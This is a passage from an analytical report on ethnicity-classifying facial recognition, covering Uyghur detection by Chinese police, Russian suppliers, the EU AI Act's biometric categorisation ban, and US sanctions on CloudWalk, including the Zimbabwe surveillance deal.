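Errors do harm, particularly when police trust the software. A former Xinjiang officer told Kang that cameras often misidentified people, which the officer discovered by checking their identity cards. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the region's government, said officers were told that "computers cannot lie". Those were errors of face recognition, but an officer who believes a wrong name will probably believe a wrong ethnicity too. People who resemble Uyghurs, such as Uzbeks, would be most at risk, and they might have trouble persuading an officer that the software was wrong.

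A better classifier would spare most of the people who are wrongly flagged, but it would also identify Uyghurs more reliably and make them easier to find. In the hypothetical neighbourhood of 2,000 passers-by, police using a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy must check about 23 flagged people for each Uyghur they find. With a perfect classifier, they would need to check only one. They could use the time saved to check more Uyghurs. So if Wang is right about the purpose, greater accuracy makes the main harm worse, and a company that responds to critics by promising fewer errors addresses only the smaller objection.

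Tevian, a Russian developer that sold such software, made much the same point. It told IPVM that it would be "frightful" if software profiled everybody automatically and sent officers to check on minorities. Tevian thought this was impossible for now because the categories were too broad and the precision too low, but said that much better algorithms could make it possible. It also doubted that police in such a "dystopia" would bother with ethnic classification, since they would probably have everyone's photograph and could use face recognition instead. This description of policing fits Xinjiang fairly well, but is less accurate for cities far from it.

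### The Russian suppliers

IPVM's 2021 report *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* covered Tevian, AxxonSoft, NtechLab and VisionLabs. All four supplied the Russian government, but neither IPVM nor Reuters, which investigated separately, could confirm that Russian police used the ethnicity functions.

AxxonSoft's manual listed the categories "Mongoloid", "Negroid", "Caucasoid" and "East Indian". The company said it had inadvertently taken the function from other developers' software, that it opposed discrimination, and that the software could not tell Central Asian migrants from Russian citizens. It removed the references and disabled the feature. NtechLab said recognising ethnicity helped to avoid bias in face recognition and that it had never delivered the function to a customer. VisionLabs said its "ethnicity estimator" was for checking that face recognition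 worked equally well across races, and that it had not sold a single licence. Tevian supplied the function along with its other algorithms and did not know which partners used it.

AxxonSoft later named Tevian and VisionLabs as the sources of its ethnicity function. This appears to conflict with VisionLabs' statement, though AxxonSoft may have built in the connection without anyone buying a licence to activate it.

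Checking for bias is a legitimate reason to have such a classifier, because a developer cannot find out whether face recognition fails more often for one group without knowing who belongs to it. But that better explains why a developer would use the classifier in its own tests than why the feature would appear in a customer's manual. Tevian said the function was often a "check mark" on a list, included because competitors had it. CloudWalk could have advertised its feature for a similar reason.

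Ethnic classification is not unique to China. But the Russian products used crude categories that cover much of the world, and IPVM found none that singled out one minority. In China, by contrast, it found police asking for such a product and a ministry drafting a standard for it.

### The European ban

*Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which lists forbidden practices, bans selling or using systems that categorise individuals by biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership or sexual orientation. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from March 2026, explains that the ban binds both the companies that provide such systems and the organisations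 that use them.

A Uyghur alarm looks like the kind of system the ban is meant to prevent. A supplier might object that the article mentions race but not ethnicity, whereas EU data protection law mentions both. The exception for law enforcement is a bigger problem. The ban does not cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or, in the words that follow, "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read alone, that second phrase could exempt almost anything police do with facial data.

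The European Commission's guidelines suggest a narrower reading. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the exemption covers labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, including for law enforcement. *EU AI Act unpacked #28*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, adds that the labelling must be strictly necessary. On that reading, police could perhaps sort stored footage by ethnicity while looking for a suspect, but could not have cameras raise an alarm whenever a member of some minority walked past. The two uses are hard to separate, because a system can store a picture and label it a second later. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts will have to decide how broad the exemption is.

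## The US sanctions on CloudWalk and the company's response

Between 2020 and 2022, the United States put CloudWalk on three lists that restrict what it can buy, who can trade its shares and whether the US military can do business with it. None of them prevents CloudWalk from making Uyghur detection software or selling it to Chinese police.

### The Entity List

The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, and anyone sending goods covered by US export rules to an organisation on it needs a licence. In October 2019, six months after Mozur's article, the department added 28 organisations that it accused of involvement in human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Biometric Update's *U.S. drops Entity List hammer on Chinese facial recognition unicorns* names Hikvision, Dahua, Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and the speech recognition company iFlytek among them. CloudWalk was not added, although its advertised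 Uyghur alert was already public knowledge.

The US Commerce Department announced CloudWalk's listing on 22 May 2020 (Capobianco, Dukic and colleagues, 2020, *China Entity List designations*). The listing took effect on 5 June, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Government Adds Thirty Three Entities* (2020). Of the 33, Commerce listed 24 organisations and people for involvement in military activities, and nine organisations, including CloudWalk, over Xinjiang.

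*Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020), a final rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence to supply any item covered by US export rules if CloudWalk is the buyer, a middleman or the final user. Exporters cannot use any of the usual exceptions. Officials presume that they will refuse an application, except for a few kinds of equipment, such as protection against chemical and biological agents, which they consider case by case.

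The listing leaves a gap for hardware that CloudWalk's customers buy themselves. If a police force that is not on the list buys servers with American processors, and CloudWalk supplies only the software, CloudWalk is arguably neither the buyer nor the user of the hardware. The listing also does not stop Americans from buying CloudWalk's products.

Commerce can list a company without proving its case in court. A committee of officials from several departments needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee adds companies by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them. The law exempts listings from public consultation, so CloudWalk had no formal opportunity to comment beforehand. Commerce did not publish the facts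 it relied on.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published a very general reason for the sanctions. It wrote that all nine organisations "have been implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of repression, mass detention, forced labour and high-technology surveillance against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. One of the nine is a textile company, so presumably not every part of the charge applies to all nine. The U.S. Department of Commerce was slightly more precise in a press release, *Commerce Department to Add Nine Chinese Entities Related to Human Rights Abuses*. It accused the textile company and a police forensic institute of "engaging in" abuses, and CloudWalk and six others of "enabling" high-technology surveillance in the region.

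Commerce did not mention face recognition, ethnicity or alerts in either document. The charge also concerns Xinjiang, whereas most of the evidence about Uyghur detection comes from other parts of China. But Zhou's team had worked on systems in Xinjiang before CloudWalk existed. Commerce could have put CloudWalk on the Entity List for supplying ordinary face recognition there, even if the company never built a Uyghur detector.

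CloudWalk was still on the list in July 2026, according to *Part 744—Control Policy* in eCFR, the government's online version of the regulations. Its entry has hardly changed since 2020, when Commerce agreed to consider exports for detecting and treating infectious disease case by case. In October 2022 Commerce extended Dahua's licence requirement to certain goods made outside the United States with American technology, but it has not done so for CloudWalk.

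### The ban on trading its shares

On 16 December 2021 the Treasury added CloudWalk and seven other companies to its NS-CMIC List, which names companies it considers part of China's "military-industrial complex". US persons may not buy or sell these companies' publicly traded securities, or investments designed to follow their price. The entry reproduced in BankersOnline's *OFAC updates its lists* (2021) sets 14 February 2022 as the start of the ban on CloudWalk and gives existing investors until 16 December 2022 to sell. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) explains that investors can keep securities they bought before a listing, but may be unable to sell them without the government's permission.

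CloudWalk was not publicly traded when the ban began. *CloudWalk Technology*, a dossier from SpyLedger, an online database of surveillance companies, dates the Shanghai listing to 27 May 2022, more than three months later. The ban therefore kept ordinary American investors out from the first day of trading and could not have caused a sell-off. SpyLedger found no sign that the Treasury had removed CloudWalk from its sanctions list by June 2026.

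The U.S. Department of the Treasury was much more specific than Commerce had been. It wrote that CloudWalk had developed face recognition software "designed to track and surveil" ethnic minorities, "including Tibetans and Uyghurs", and to alert the authorities if too many people gathered. The claim about minorities may explain why officials chose CloudWalk, but the listing did not legally depend on it. The Treasury only had to determine that CloudWalk "operates or has operated in the surveillance technology sector" of China's economy, which a company that sells face recognition to police clearly does.

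### The list of "Chinese military companies"

The Defense Department added CloudWalk to its Section 1260H list on 5 October 2022 (the date is from FEOC Platform, a website that tracks such lists). Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the department to identify "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States.

The act did not immediately penalize listed companies, but Congress has since added several penalties. Kobes and colleagues report that since January 2026 the department's contractors have needed a waiver to use listed companies' AI products on its contracts. Since 30 June 2026 the department itself has not been allowed to sign contracts with listed companies. From June 2027 it will not be able to buy other companies' goods that contain a listed company's products. These rules probably cost CloudWalk very little, because it was never likely to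 sell much face recognition to the US military, though they could matter a great deal to a battery or computer maker.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (June 2026) still listed CloudWalk. The department's first reason is that CloudWalk is indirectly owned by, and affiliated with, the Chinese government body that supervises state-owned companies. Its second is that CloudWalk holds the title of "Little Giant", which the Chinese government awards to promising specialised firms and which the department treats as state assistance connected with military-industrial planning.

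CloudWalk's entry mentions neither Uyghurs nor surveillance. Apart from the company name, it is the same as the entry for Unitree, a robot maker. The department added Alibaba in the same update, also for its connections with the state, without mentioning the Uyghur label in Alibaba's cloud software. According to the notice, every listed company operates directly or indirectly in the United States, but CloudWalk's entry describes no American business.

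### Did the 2019 reporting lead to the sanctions?

The Treasury's listing is the only sanction that could be read as official confirmation of what the Times reported, because neither Commerce nor the Defense Department mentioned an alert.

The Treasury's sentence closely resembles the 2019 accounts of CloudWalk's marketing. Both describe software that watches a minority and warns the authorities when its members gather, which is unusual enough that the resemblance is probably not a coincidence. The Treasury cited no source, but in the same press release it wrote that Megvii's software could recognise Uyghurs and send automated alarms to the government, as IPVM had reported a year earlier. Officials seem to have relied on public reporting for at least some of their descriptions.

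If they did so for CloudWalk, the press release adds no new evidence and only repeats the advertisement's claim secondhand, with "offered" changed to "developed".

The Treasury's mention of Tibetans doesn't match the accounts of CloudWalk's 2019 marketing, which mention Uyghurs and "sensitive groups" but not Tibetans. The Treasury may have had another source, perhaps a company document or intelligence that it did not want to publish, or an official may have interpreted "sensitive groups" broadly. The mention of Tibetans is the best reason to think that the Treasury had information the newspapers did not, but it is weak evidence.

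The timing is the most useful evidence of why Commerce added CloudWalk to the Entity List. Commerce left CloudWalk out when it listed other companies in October 2019 and added it seven months later, though no new public evidence about its Uyghur alert seems to have appeared in between. If a newspaper report had been enough, CloudWalk should have been listed in October. Mozur's article may well have drawn officials' attention to the company, but they probably wanted something more before they acted, or had other reasons for the order in which they listed companies.

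### CloudWalk's statement and China's protest

CloudWalk responded to the Commerce listing in May 2020. *33 more Chinese firms listed on the U.S. Entity List* (CnTechPost, 2020) quotes the company as saying that it regretted the decision and had prepared for it. The company also said it complied strictly with the laws of the countries and regions concerned, had strict ethical standards for the use of AI, and served its customers with technology it had developed itself. *US blacklisting of Chinese high-tech firms opposed* (Fan, 2020), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports much the same reply.

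As quoted, the statement does not address the allegation about Uyghurs. Saying that it complies with the law is not a denial, because China's national standards recommended that surveillance systems recognise ethnicity. A company could have followed those standards by building what CloudWalk advertised. The reference to ethical standards is closer to a denial, but CloudWalk did not say whether its standards ruled out sorting people by ethnicity. The part about its own technology seems meant for customers and investors who wondered whether the company could manage without American suppliers.

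CloudWalk's failure to deny Commerce's allegation is only weak evidence that the allegation was true. Huawei, Megvii and Alibaba did deny targeting ethnic groups later that year, but they were answering questions about particular documents, whereas Commerce had accused CloudWalk only in general terms. CloudWalk was also preparing to go public, and its lawyers may have advised it to say as little as possible. Its statement came 19 months before the Treasury's more detailed charge, so CloudWalk could not have been responding to that.

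The Chinese government objected more strongly, demanding that the United States withdraw the restrictions and accusing it of interfering in China's affairs, according to Biometric Update's *Chinese government and biometrics suppliers respond to U.S. Entity List expansion*. Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the move had "violated basic norms of international relations".

This is an objection to the United States punishing Chinese companies for what they do in China, and it would apply whether or not a company had sold Uyghur alarms. It isn't a very strong objection to most of what Commerce did, since any country may decide what its own exporters sell. It has more force against Commerce's requirement for a licence when somebody in a third country re-exports American goods to CloudWalk, or when another company passes them to CloudWalk within China.

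### The agreement with Zimbabwe

The Treasury's other charge against CloudWalk concerns surveillance in Zimbabwe, not Uyghurs. It wrote that in 2018 the company and Zimbabwe's government agreed to install a mass surveillance network there. The agreement required the government to send images from the network to CloudWalk's offices in China, where the company would use them to improve its software's ability to recognise people "based on skin pigmentation". The Treasury probably meant that CloudWalk wanted its face recognition software to get better at telling dark-skinned people apart, although the phrase could be read literally as sorting people by skin colour.

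CloudWalk had a good technical reason to want the images. A neural network trained almost entirely on Chinese faces learns to distinguish those faces but may mistake one Zimbabwean for another. To correct this, developers need several photographs of each of many Zimbabweans. Surveillance video can provide these even without names, because successive frames show the same person. But frames taken seconds apart look very similar, so camera images that the government had linked to identity photographs would have been more useful to CloudWalk.

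The objection for Zimbabweans is that their government had agreed to give pictures of their faces to a foreign company that would profit from them. People walking past a camera could hardly have consented to that.

The Treasury cited the agreement as an example of CloudWalk's technology being "used outside of China", but didn't say whether anyone had installed the cameras or whether Zimbabwe had sent any images. More than three years had passed since the deal, and officials would probably have mentioned a working network if they had known of one. Governments often sign ambitious technology agreements and then run out of money or lose interest, so the agreement doesn't establish that CloudWalk got what it wanted from Zimbabwe.

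### Effects on the company

CloudWalk had expected to be put on the Entity List. An unnamed insider told the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, which CnTechPost quotes, that the company had been on its guard since the United States acted against the telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei. It had been keeping out foreign investment and replacing foreign suppliers with Chinese ones. The insider expected little direct loss from the listing but said that future work with American suppliers such as Nvidia would suffer.

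That is roughly what one would expect, since the list does not take away processors a company already owns, and a trained network can keep recognising faces without new chips. The company would have difficulty later, when it needs to replace its machines or train larger networks. Still, the insider had a reason to play down the damage. Biometric Update's *Biometrics providers among Chinese companies added to U.S. Entity List* notes that CloudWalk had just raised $250 million and was planning to go public.

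Fan quotes Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese telecommunications industry group, as saying that American chip companies would suffer more than the Chinese companies on the list. That can't be true of CloudWalk, whose 2018 revenue was only about $70 million, though it might be true of Huawei, which bought chips in enormous quantities.

In May 2020 CloudWalk planned to list its shares in Shanghai by the end of the year. It did not list until May 2022, and the shares sold at a reduced price. The sanctions may have contributed to the delay and the lower price by frightening off investors or giving Chinese regulators more to ask about. But US law does not bind the Shanghai exchange, and CloudWalk had been losing money since long before the sanctions, which could easily have made its shares hard to sell anyway. The sanctions did not stop the company from raising money in China.

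The sanctions' effect on CloudWalk's technology is even harder to isolate. According to SpyLedger, CloudWalk released a test version of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in 2023. Training one takes far more computing power than training a face classifier, so a shortage of Nvidia's processors would have hurt this work most. But from October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all of China, so CloudWalk would have struggled to buy them even if the Commerce Department had never listed it.

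None of this would have made much difference to Uyghur detection, because the classifier is small, it runs on modest hardware, and its customers were Chinese police. Hikvision's experience suggests that even a company on the Entity List can keep using American chips. The county awarded the Chengmai contract three years after Commerce listed Hikvision, and The China Project reported in 2023 that the cameras in the contract used Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it could not control resales.
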